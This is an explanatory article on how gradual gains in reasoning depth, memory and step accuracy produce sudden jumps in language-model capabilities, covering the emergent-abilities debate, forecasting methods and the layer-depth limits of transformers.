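# How gradual gains in reasoning depth, memory and control can produce sudden new AI capabilities

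## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is the point at which an AI system goes from almost never completing a task to usually completing it. A system can cross this point while improving gradually. For example, the number of reasoning steps it can chain together may grow steadily for years before reaching the number the task requires. People who track only whether the system completes the task see almost no progress during those years, then a sudden improvement.

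According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, sudden gains matter in practice because they leave developers and governments much less time to prepare for a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting serious software flaws, than they would have if it developed gradually over several models.

### Language models and their parts

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it, which can be words, parts of words, or digits. Developers train the network on a huge body of text, making small adjustments to its parameters to improve its predictions. Almost any task can take the form of a text to continue. For example, Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani point out in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in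 Large Language Models* (2022) that a model translates when it correctly continues a sentence beginning "The Swahili translation of".

Most current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar processing stages called layers. Each token has its own list of numbers. A layer first adds information from earlier tokens to each list, then transforms each list separately and passes the results to the next layer. GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one output token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again to produce the next one. The model therefore uses the same number of layers for every token, however hard the token is to predict.

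Chain of thought is a way around that restriction. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and later forward passes take those steps as input, so the computation can involve far more sequential steps than the model has layers. The effect can be very large. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports multiplication tests in which an answer counted only if its first 15 significant digits were all correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.8% with reasoning set to maximum and 14.2% with it set to minimum, while DeepSeek v3.1 scored 63.6% with reasoning and 20.2% without. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to the same technique, which it calls inference-time scaling.

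The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, counting both the text it receives and the text it generates. Text outside the window does not affect the output unless another program puts it back in. A model can also make poor use of a long text that fits in the window, so the window's size is only an upper bound on how much text the model can use.

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model generates a command, such as to run a search or a program, the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the context, and the model generates the next command. A single task may take hundreds of turns.

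Scaling means training bigger models on more data with more computation, which researchers count in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. CSET explains that a model's ability to predict unseen text improves smoothly and predictably with scale. But its scores on particular tasks change much less smoothly.

### A rising quantity and a fixed demand

One way to explain why new capabilities can appear suddenly is to assign each task a demand, meaning the amount of depth, memory or accuracy a system needs to complete it. The demand stays fixed while the system improves, and the system begins to succeed at the task when its depth, memory or accuracy passes that demand.

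In a made-up example, a quantity starts at 1 unit and grows by 30% a year, so after *t* years it equals 1.3^*t*. Three tasks require 2, 5 and 20 units. A task that requires *D* units becomes possible when 1.3^*t* = *D*, or *t* = ln *D* / ln 1.3. The developer releases one new version at the end of each year.

| Demand | Quantity reaches it after | First version that succeeds | Quantity in that version |
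|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 2.6 years | year 3 | 2.2 units |
| 5 units | 6.1 years | year 7 | 6.3 units |
| 20 units | 11.4 years | year 12 | 23.3 units |

Growth in this system never speeds up. The quantity nearly triples between year 7 and year 11, when it reaches 17.9 units, but the versions of years 8 to 11 fail at the same tasks as the version of year 7. An observer with only these three tests could reasonably conclude that progress had stopped. The waiting time depends on ratios, so each doubling of the demand adds 2.6 years, whether it goes from 1 to 2 units or from 10 to 20.

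Real systems vary from one attempt to the next, which makes the change from failure to success less abrupt. Suppose the amount available on a given attempt can fall anywhere within 10% of the typical value. The five-unit task then starts to succeed occasionally after about 5.8 years and succeeds every time after about 6.5. The system goes from never succeeding to always succeeding in roughly nine months, while the growth rate stays at 30%.

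The example also shows how a smooth overall score can hide jumps. The average score on a suite of hundreds of tasks, with demands spread between 1 and 20 units, would rise fairly steadily because each small gain passes the threshold for some of the tasks. If most of the tasks have similar demands, the average jumps too.

### Depth, memory and control

Three quantities seem especially likely to work in this way. Multiplying 47 by 86 in one's head calls on all of them.

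Compositional depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a system can carry out when each operation needs the result of the one before. In 47 × 86, the final addition cannot start until both partial products (3,760 and 282) exist, and each of those takes several steps. Memory span is the amount of task information a system can keep and use correctly at one time. In this example, the system has to keep 3,760 while working out 282. Control fidelity is how reliably a system carries out the intended next step, keeps to its goal, and catches and repairs its errors. Someone who drops a zero and gets 658 has failed at control, unless they notice that the answer must be near 4,000 and go back to fix the mistake.

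Language models have rough counterparts to reasoning depth, memory and control. The number of layers affects depth, because a forward pass can run only so many steps in sequence. The context window affects memory span. Control includes the ability to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, which Bengio and colleagues list among the tasks that were still difficult for general-purpose systems in early 2026.

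This grouping is for convenience. No accepted theory reduces AI capability to three quantities, and each is studied in a separate literature with its own methods. The quantities also affect one another. Chain of thought, for instance, increases reasoning depth, but the extra steps take up room in the context window, and each step can introduce an error.

### Hard limits, steep rises and critical points

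"Threshold" covers at least three different situations, and they call for different expectations about what comes next.

A hard limit is a threshold below which a system cannot do a task at all, whatever its training, so only a change to the system itself helps. For example, an eight-bit counter can hold only the values 0 to 255. It cannot reach 300, however good the rest of the program is, but adding a ninth bit solves the problem.

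In a steep rise, success changes smoothly, but most of the change falls within a narrow range of the underlying quantity. Consider a commuter whose trip to the station takes 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If she allows 16 minutes, she catches the train about 2% of the time, and if she allows 24, about 98% of the time. Her chances rise gradually with each extra minute. Someone who recorded only whether she caught the train would still see something close to a switch, but could have predicted it by timing the trips.

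A critical point is a value at which a system's long-run behaviour changes in kind. An epidemic is the standard everyday example, with a critical point of exactly 1 new infection per infected person. If each person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak of 1,000 cases shrinks to about 120 new cases after twenty rounds of infection and eventually dies out. At 1.1, it grows to about 6,700 and is still growing. After one round, however, the difference is only 900 cases versus 1,100, so a short test can easily miss which side of a critical point a system is on.

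All three can look the same on a chart of success against model size, with a flat line followed by a sharp rise. Telling them apart requires measuring the underlying quantity or making a mathematical argument about what the system can compute.

### The emergent abilities of 2022

The question in its present form goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and added that nobody could therefore have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. It took the word from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who drew on the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". In the study of complex systems, emergence usually means instead that the behaviour of a whole, such as an ant colony, is difficult to work out from its parts.

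CSET points out that the definition, read literally, does not require suddenness. It would also cover a professional basketball player's skills, which were absent at age five and developed through years of small improvements. Wei and colleagues clearly meant sudden gains, where performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it.

Arithmetic is a well-known example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation. Scores then rose sharply at 2·10^22 FLOPs, in a model with 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply only at 10^23 FLOPs, in a model with 68 billion parameters. This fivefold difference in computation on the same test suggests that training computation is only a rough proxy for what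 the task requires.

The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has results for a simpler task, two-digit addition, with solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | XL | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 8.9% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 100% |

Doubling the model's size from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters raised the score from 11.9% to 55.5%. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* describes GPT-3's curve for multi-digit addition as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters. That is slightly too simple here, because the score had already risen from 4.5% to 11.9% before the large jump. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for four- and five-digit addition and subtraction at 3.1·10^23 FLOPs, about thirteen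 times the figure for three digits. This is expected if longer sums are more demanding, though a handful of models is weak evidence for any particular curve.

Averaging over subjects did not always remove the jump. On MMLU, an exam that covers 57 topics from law to mathematics, models trained with around 10^22 FLOPs or less did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3·10^23 to 5·10^23 FLOPs did substantially better. Many of the topics may have shared some demand, such as handling the exam's format, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

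Another of their cases shows the risk of declaring a limit too early. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, even at their largest sizes, failed Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 2.5·10^24 FLOPs without the redesign those developers had proposed, so the earlier models had been below the threshold.

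These thresholds have since moved. Wei and colleagues already knew of 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. They suggested that better training data and a different way of splitting numbers into digits might explain this. Three years later, *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) tested three-digit addition on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, smaller than the GPT-3 model that had only begun to manage such sums. The models got between 98.5% and 100% right. Those sums involved no carrying, so they were easier than the general case, but the comparison still counts against treating any parameter count as the threshold for a skill.

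Wei and colleagues offered few explanations. One was that a problem with *l* sequential steps might require a model at least on the order of *l* layers deep, which would be a hard limit for a single forward pass. They also compared the sudden pattern to a phase transition, like water freezing, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, uses the same analogy. The analogy suggests a critical point, which the scaling curves don't establish. The curves may not even show a sudden change in the models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics have argued since 2023 that the suddenness comes from the scoring.

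## How smooth gains in step accuracy become a jump in task success

The critics start by noting that on many of the disputed tasks, one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A four-digit sum with three correct digits gets no marks, and a program with one wrong line may not run. On such tasks, small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase how often a system completes the whole task.

### From steps to whole tasks

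Step accuracy, written *p*, is the probability that a system gets one step right. The step error rate is *e* = 1 − *p*. Suppose that *p* is the same at every step, that a mistake at one step makes mistakes elsewhere neither more nor less likely, and that the system never repairs a mistake. It then gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and a task of *n* steps with probability

success = *p*^*n*

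The horizon is the task length at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*. Setting *p*^*n* = *s* and taking logarithms gives *n* ln *p* = ln *s*, so

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same result from the same assumptions.

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 0.003% |
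| 95% | 14 steps | 0.6% |
| 98% | 34 steps | 13% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% |

Raising step accuracy from 98% to 99% nearly triples success on the 100-step task. When the error rate *e* is small, ln *p* is close to −*e*, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69/*e* and doubles each time the error rate halves. The horizon also depends heavily on how much reliability the user wants. At any given step accuracy, the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is only one sixty-ninth as long.

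Progress can therefore look slow and fast at the same time. For the 50% horizon to double every period, starting from a single step, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gain per period shrinks from 21 points to 2. On a test made of single questions, progress would seem to be slowing, even though the tasks the system could complete half the time had grown from 1 step to 32.

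Real systems don't meet the assumptions exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, without writing out any intermediate steps. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% accuracy, they would have completed 69 turns without a mistake half the time. But errors became more frequent as the run went on, and even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. That works out at an average accuracy of no more than 95.5% per turn.

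Differences between tasks can instead make success higher than the formula predicts. Imagine a system that gets 99.9% of steps right on familiar tasks and 90% on unfamiliar ones. Each task has 100 steps, and half of the tasks are familiar. The system's average step accuracy is about 95%, for which the formula gives 0.6% success, but it completes 45% of the tasks, nearly all of them familiar. An average can thus be badly misleading. A mixture of easy and hard tasks also spreads the rise in success over a wider range of step accuracy.

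### Why the axis matters

Whether the rise in *p*^*n* looks sudden depends on which variable is on the horizontal axis. The table gives the step accuracy a system needs to complete 10% and 90% of tasks at each of three lengths.

| Steps | Accuracy for 10% success | Accuracy for 90% success | Difference | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.4% | 98.95% | 19.5 points | 19.6 times |
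| 100 | 97.7% | 99.89% | 2.2 points | 21.6 times |
| 1,000 | 99.77% | 99.989% | 0.22 points | 21.8 times |

The longer the task, the narrower the range of step accuracy over which it goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. For the thousand-step task, that range is about a fifth of a percentage point, so its curve rises almost vertically at the right-hand edge of the chart.

All three curves have almost the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of the error rate. Since *p*^*n* = exp(*n* ln *p*), success depends only on *n* multiplied by −ln *p*, which is roughly the expected number of mistakes in the task when the error rate is small. Success is 10% when this product is 2.30 and 90% when it is 0.105. Raising success from 10% to 90% therefore requires dividing −ln *p* by about 22, or halving it about 4.5 times, regardless of the task's length.

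The logarithmic axis is the natural choice if errors fall by a steady percentage each year. For example, a developer might start with a step error rate of 20% and halve it every year.

| Year | Step error rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 78% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.63% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 0.16% | 98% | 86% | 21% |
| 9 | 0.04% | 99.6% | 96% | 68% |
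| 11 | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

Success on the 100-step task takes about four and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%. The thousand-step task takes just as long, but its rise starts about three years later. Compounding alone therefore doesn't make success on longer tasks rise more abruptly over time. If it does rise more abruptly, there must be another cause, such as an error rate that falls faster and faster or a large gap between one model and the next. For example, a new release that cuts the step error rate from 2% to 0.4% immediately raises success on 100-step tasks from 13% to 67%.

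Compounding produces a long stretch in which the task success rate barely seems to change. Halving a small error rate per step roughly takes the square root of the task success rate, so with repeated halvings a system that starts at 0.01% goes to 1%, 10%, 32%, 56% and then 75%. Hardly anyone would notice the first gain, although it takes the same proportional reduction in step errors as the later ones.

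### The argument that emergence is a mirage

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used the same formula to challenge reports of sudden new abilities. It proposed that the models had improved smoothly and that researchers' scoring had made the improvement look like a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues treat each token of an answer as a step and link step accuracy to the size of the network. Developers track a language model's errors through its loss, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually came next in a text. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If a model with *N* parameters has a loss of (*N*/*c*)^α per token, where *c* is a constant and α is negative, its step accuracy *p* is exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α). It then gets all *L* tokens of an answer right with probability exp(−*L*(*N*/*c*)^α), and the expected number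 of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*). As the model grows, the probability of getting a long answer completely right stays near zero and then climbs steeply, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls gradually throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors aren't really independent and use the formula only as an approximation.

The steepness of the climb depends on α. Raising success from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold fall in error, which requires *N* to grow by a factor of 22^(1/|α|). That factor is 22 if α is −1 but about 480 if α is −0.5. So the model produces something like a jump only if loss on the task falls quickly as *N* grows.

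Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having OpenAI's GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to reach the right answer. By that measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

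They also wrote more test questions, because a small test can miss rare successes. A system that succeeds 0.6% of the time has a 55% chance of getting all 100 questions wrong on a 100-question test. On the larger tests, even the smallest model beat chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as *p*^*L* predicts.

This evidence comes from only four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, because OpenAI's public interface offered no others at the time. The arithmetic thresholds that Wei and colleagues reported for GPT-3 lie between the two largest, which differ 26-fold in size. A smooth line through four points is weak evidence of how performance changes within that gap.

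The published GPT-3 scores for two-digit addition allow a rough check. If all the sums are equally hard, −ln(success) is proportional to −ln *p*, whatever the number of steps. Between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, the error per step, measured as −ln *p*, fell by 12%. Between 6.7 and 13 billion, where success jumped, it fell by 72% for a proportionally smaller increase in size. Exact-match scoring can exaggerate steady progress, but it can't account for this faster fall. Accuracy per step seems to have improved much faster in that interval, though the comparison rests on a single trained model at each size.

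For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They computed an emergence score for each combination of task, scoring method and model family. The score divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes, so a curve with one big jump gets a high value. At most 5 of the 39 preferred scoring methods in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, just two methods, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed abilities. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each method, because a very common method would account for many claims anyway.

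Multiple-choice grade produces jumps in a different way from *p*^*n*. It gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise, so a small shift in probability can flip a question from wrong to right. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models showed a jump under this grade, the jump disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the models with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

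In their last experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when they counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they haven't ruled out genuine emergent abilities.

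### Complete results and partial credit

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) accept the arithmetic but question its relevance, because in many practical and policy settings people care about all-or-nothing outcomes. An attacker's program either gets into the network or it doesn't, and a customer won't pay for 95% of a working payroll system. For someone worried about a dangerous capability, the exact-match curve describes the danger, and the smooth curve is useful mainly because it may help predict the exact-match curve.

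Partial credit can also hide a real change in what a system does. Imagine a program that adds four-digit numbers column by column but never carries. It always gets the units digit right and gets each of the other three right about half the time, for a digit score of 64%. It gets all four digits right in only 17% of sums, those in which none of the four columns needs a carry from another. If it then learns to carry, both scores rise to 100%. The exact-match score, which rises more sharply, gives the better picture here because the program has gained a procedure it lacked.

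Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, make a related objection to the Brier score. On a four-option test with evenly distributed answers, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages a Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, and lower is better. The second score is half the first, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore count only improvements beyond the score a model gets by giving every option equal probability. On the four LaMDA tasks, they found that only the largest model beat that score, which would restore the jump. They had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had normalised the scores, so this result is less certain than the general objection.

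The probability of the correct option, taken alone, has a similar weakness. During training, a model can raise the probability of both the right and the wrong options just because it has learned what answers to such questions look like. Its score on a multiple-choice test depends on the difference between those probabilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

A claim of emergence needs evidence from more than one score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, recommends trying a continuous score, separating easy from hard questions, varying the prompt, removing its worked examples, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Few published claims have passed all of these checks, but some have passed the first.

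Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's performance on 12 benchmarks with its loss on the training text, rather than with its size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were small models with a lot of training or large ones with less. On eight benchmarks, performance improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. At a loss of 2.2, a model typically gave about 11% probability to the token that came next.

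The four benchmarks were MMLU, a 57-subject exam; C-Eval, a Chinese exam; GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues also scored the two exams by the Brier score and by the probability of the correct option. Both measures became better than guessing at about the same loss as accuracy did. Snell and colleagues likewise found that emergence on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, persisted when they used a continuous score based on probability.

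A threshold in loss would help explain why thresholds in model size have moved so much. Du and colleagues use a standard scaling law in which loss falls with size as *L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α, with α now positive and *L*∞ the loss that remains however large the model gets. If an ability requires a loss below η, a model needs at least *N*₀(η − *L*∞)^(−1/α) parameters to have it. More or better training data lowers the loss at a given size, so a smaller model can reach η. On MMLU, for example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

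Du and colleagues found a delayed start more than a leap, since performance climbed gradually once loss had passed the threshold. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens. It is unclear why four such different tests share this threshold. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, and GSM8K isn't multiple-choice. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests are harder.

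Other studies look for sudden changes within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked continuous properties of the text that small models generated during training, such as word length and vocabulary, and found that several changed abruptly at the same time. Hard cutoffs in a test can't explain these changes. Wei and colleagues' charts make a different claim, because they compare separate models of different sizes. A jump during training becomes a jump across sizes only if models on one side of some size tend to make it and models on the other side don't.

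*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps in capability but not all. The review treats it as an open problem which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

### Differences between training runs

Charts of ability against size usually show one model at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers train many models of the same size. Two runs with identical data and settings still differ in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

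Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the results split into two clusters: some runs handled the longer sums well and others failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually, apart from one abrupt change between two and three layers. The most common result, however, jumped from failure to success. Depending on the seeds, scores in a single series of increasingly large models could therefore jump suddenly or rise in a fairly straight line.

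Training only one model of each size can be misleading. Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next size up. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like emergence. It also has a 9% chance of seeing the reverse, in which case the ability would seem to vanish in the larger model.

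To check whether exact-match scoring had produced the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which varies continuously. The clusters remained. The successful cluster first appeared at three layers in one set of experiments and at two attention heads per layer in another. (Attention heads are the units in a layer that gather information from other tokens.) Models with a single layer never solved longer problems than those they had trained on, however wide the layer. These minimum sizes resemble a hard limit on what a system can learn, but most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes, so anyone who took that later jump for the minimum would have overestimated it.

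Because training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its final layers at random 80 times, and continued training each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they didn't produce a valid answer choice. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near 0% and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every copy reached roughly the guessing level or better. For a model three times as large, 10% was enough. The split persisted when they measured loss instead of accuracy, but loss on the general training text showed no clusters. The experiment mostly shows models learning to use the exam's format, since few copies scored far above guessing.

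A third experiment, on English grammar, gives a clearer idea of where clusters come from. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule and a cruder one based on word order. On sentences that distinguished the rules, three-layer models typically scored around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models had apparently settled on one rule or the other and applied it consistently.

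These results don't fully support either side of the debate. Individual models differ sharply even on a continuous score, which counts against the view that better scoring makes every jump disappear. But the model size at which the jump appears depends partly on chance, and the probability of success can change smoothly as models grow past that size. It is uncertain how much of this applies to the largest models, because the evidence comes from small transformers and partly reset models.

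*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adds a possible mechanism. Abilities again appeared abruptly, at points in training that varied with the starting parameters, and larger models acquired them more often and earlier. Each ability appeared when the model learned at least one particular attention pattern, which is a consistent way for a layer to select which earlier tokens it uses. Copying the learned pattern into a version of the model saved earlier in training could give that version the ability too, which is evidence that it had lacked the ability because it lacked the pattern.

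### What developers can predict in advance

Where *p*^*n* holds, step accuracy gives the earliest warning of a jump in task success. A few hundred tests of single steps are enough to establish that a system makes errors about 5% of the time. It will complete half of its 100-step tasks once that error rate has halved 2.9 times, to 0.69%, and half of its thousand-step tasks once it has halved 6.2 times. Testing the thousand-step task directly would be impractical at a 5% error rate, because the system would succeed about 5 times in 10^23 attempts. The forecast depends on its assumptions, however, and small errors in measured step accuracy matter more as tasks get longer. Over a thousand steps, 99.9% accuracy gives 37% success and 99.8% gives 14%, and it takes thousands of step tests to tell those two accuracies apart.

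When a task doesn't divide neatly into steps, developers can let a model attempt it many times and count the rare successes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a 2024 method by Hu and colleagues that estimates very small success rates this way and uses those of small models to predict those of larger ones. If task success follows *p*^*n*, many more attempts give only a little more warning. With about 100 attempts, a developer can detect a success rate of 1%, and the error rate per step must then halve 2.7 times for success to reach 50%. With 10,000 attempts, a developer can detect a success rate of 0.01%, which occurs only one halving earlier.

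Another way is to measure the probability a model gives to correct answers, even when it doesn't choose them. The same 2026 paper reports on DataDecide, a project that compared 25 collections of training text using models of 14 small sizes. Scores of this kind made results on five benchmarks or benchmark groups, including MMLU, over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the computation needed for the full-size models. The project aimed to choose between collections of text, which is easier than predicting when an ability will first appear.

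Snell and colleagues worked on the hardest case, in which every existing model still scores no better than chance. They looked for early signs of an ability by fine-tuning models, or training them further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss than one that only sees a few examples in its prompt, so fine-tuning weaker models can reveal an ability that stronger models will later show from prompting alone. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the higher the loss at which the ability appeared.

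To turn this into a forecast, they modeled performance as flat until loss falls to a threshold *E*, then rising linearly as loss falls further. They measured how *E* changed with the number of fine-tuning examples *D* and fitted the curve *E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*, where *k*, α and *C* are constants. Extending the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt predicts the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

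They fitted the curve to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, saved at different stages of training, and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold. By leaving out the strongest of the 3-billion-parameter versions, they then measured how early a forecast could succeed:

| Benchmark | Training computation at emergence, relative to the strongest model in the forecast |
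|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical judgements) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A factor of four isn't much warning, and it is smaller than the gap between GPT-3's and LaMDA's thresholds in arithmetic. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's predictions across a factor of 1,000, which were for tasks where models had already begun to succeed. They also applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of problems. They predicted that a model of the same kind would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no such model existed to test this.

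Signals inside the network may eventually give better forecasts. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicted when individual training runs of small models would acquire an ability, based on internal changes that precede it. After Howe fixed and registered the rule, all 10 runs of a new model and 9 of 10 runs in a new artificial language fell within the predicted intervals, with no false alarms. Howe then built a language in which the early sign was useful for another reason, and trained ten models that could not acquire the ability. The simple version of the rule raised a false alarm on all ten, while a stricter version that combined several internal signs raised none. The method works only for abilities whose precursors researchers already know, and this single-author study has not yet extended it to large models.

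## How many dependent steps fit into one forward pass

Forecasts based on step accuracy assume that a system can attempt every step of a task. A transformer that answers without writing out its working may be unable to do this. Each of its layers runs once, in a fixed order, so a long chain of dependent steps can require more sequential work than one forward pass contains. This would limit compositional depth no matter how accurate the model was on single steps.

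### Why layers limit serial work

We can picture the computation as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. At each layer, a position combines its own numbers from the layer below with those of earlier positions. Information therefore moves up and to the right, but never down. If a 28-layer model works out an intermediate result in layer 20, only layers 21 to 28 can use it, whether at that token or at later ones. The one exception is the output token, which the software feeds back in at the bottom.

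A longer prompt adds token positions but no layers, so the model can do more work in parallel but hardly any more in sequence.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper limits on the opaque serial depth of Google's Gemma 3 models. This depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations that a model can run without passing through something a person could read, such as a written token. A basic operation takes at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers counts as three operations in sequence: four sums of pairs, then two, then one. The Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters runs at most 11,662 operations in sequence for each token, and the model with 1 billion parameters runs at most 4,490. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling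 the length of the text raises that limit by just 20 operations. Most of the operations are parts of long sums, so the number of reasoning steps must be far smaller.

### What complexity theory says

Computer scientists use a class of problems called TC0 to describe what fixed-depth networks can do. A problem belongs to TC0 if circuits with a fixed number of levels can solve it for inputs of every size. The circuits may use more gates for longer inputs, but the number can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A gate may count how many of its inputs are on and compare the total with a threshold. These circuits can add and multiply numbers of any length.

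Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, build on their earlier proof that TC0 circuits can compute anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers can, provided the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only logarithmically with input length. This holds even if the model gets wider, using a longer list of numbers for each token, as long as the width grows no faster than a power of the input length. Such a transformer therefore can't solve a problem outside TC0 once the inputs get long enough.

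It is uncertain which problems lie outside TC0. In graph connectivity, for example, the task is to decide whether the links between points (vertices), like roads between towns, form a route from one given vertex to another. Nobody has proved that TC0 circuits can't solve this. Theorists doubt that they can because connectivity is among the hardest problems in a larger class called NL, so a TC0 solution would bring all of NL into TC0. The claims that transformers need more layers to handle larger maps, and to track five objects through a longer series of shuffles, therefore each rest on a widely accepted conjecture.

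Even if the conjectures are true, they concern inputs of unlimited length, so we can't use them to determine whether a 60-layer model can handle a map of fifty towns or fifty million. That depends on how fast the required number of layers grows with the size of the problem, and for many chains it grows surprisingly slowly.

### Pointer doubling

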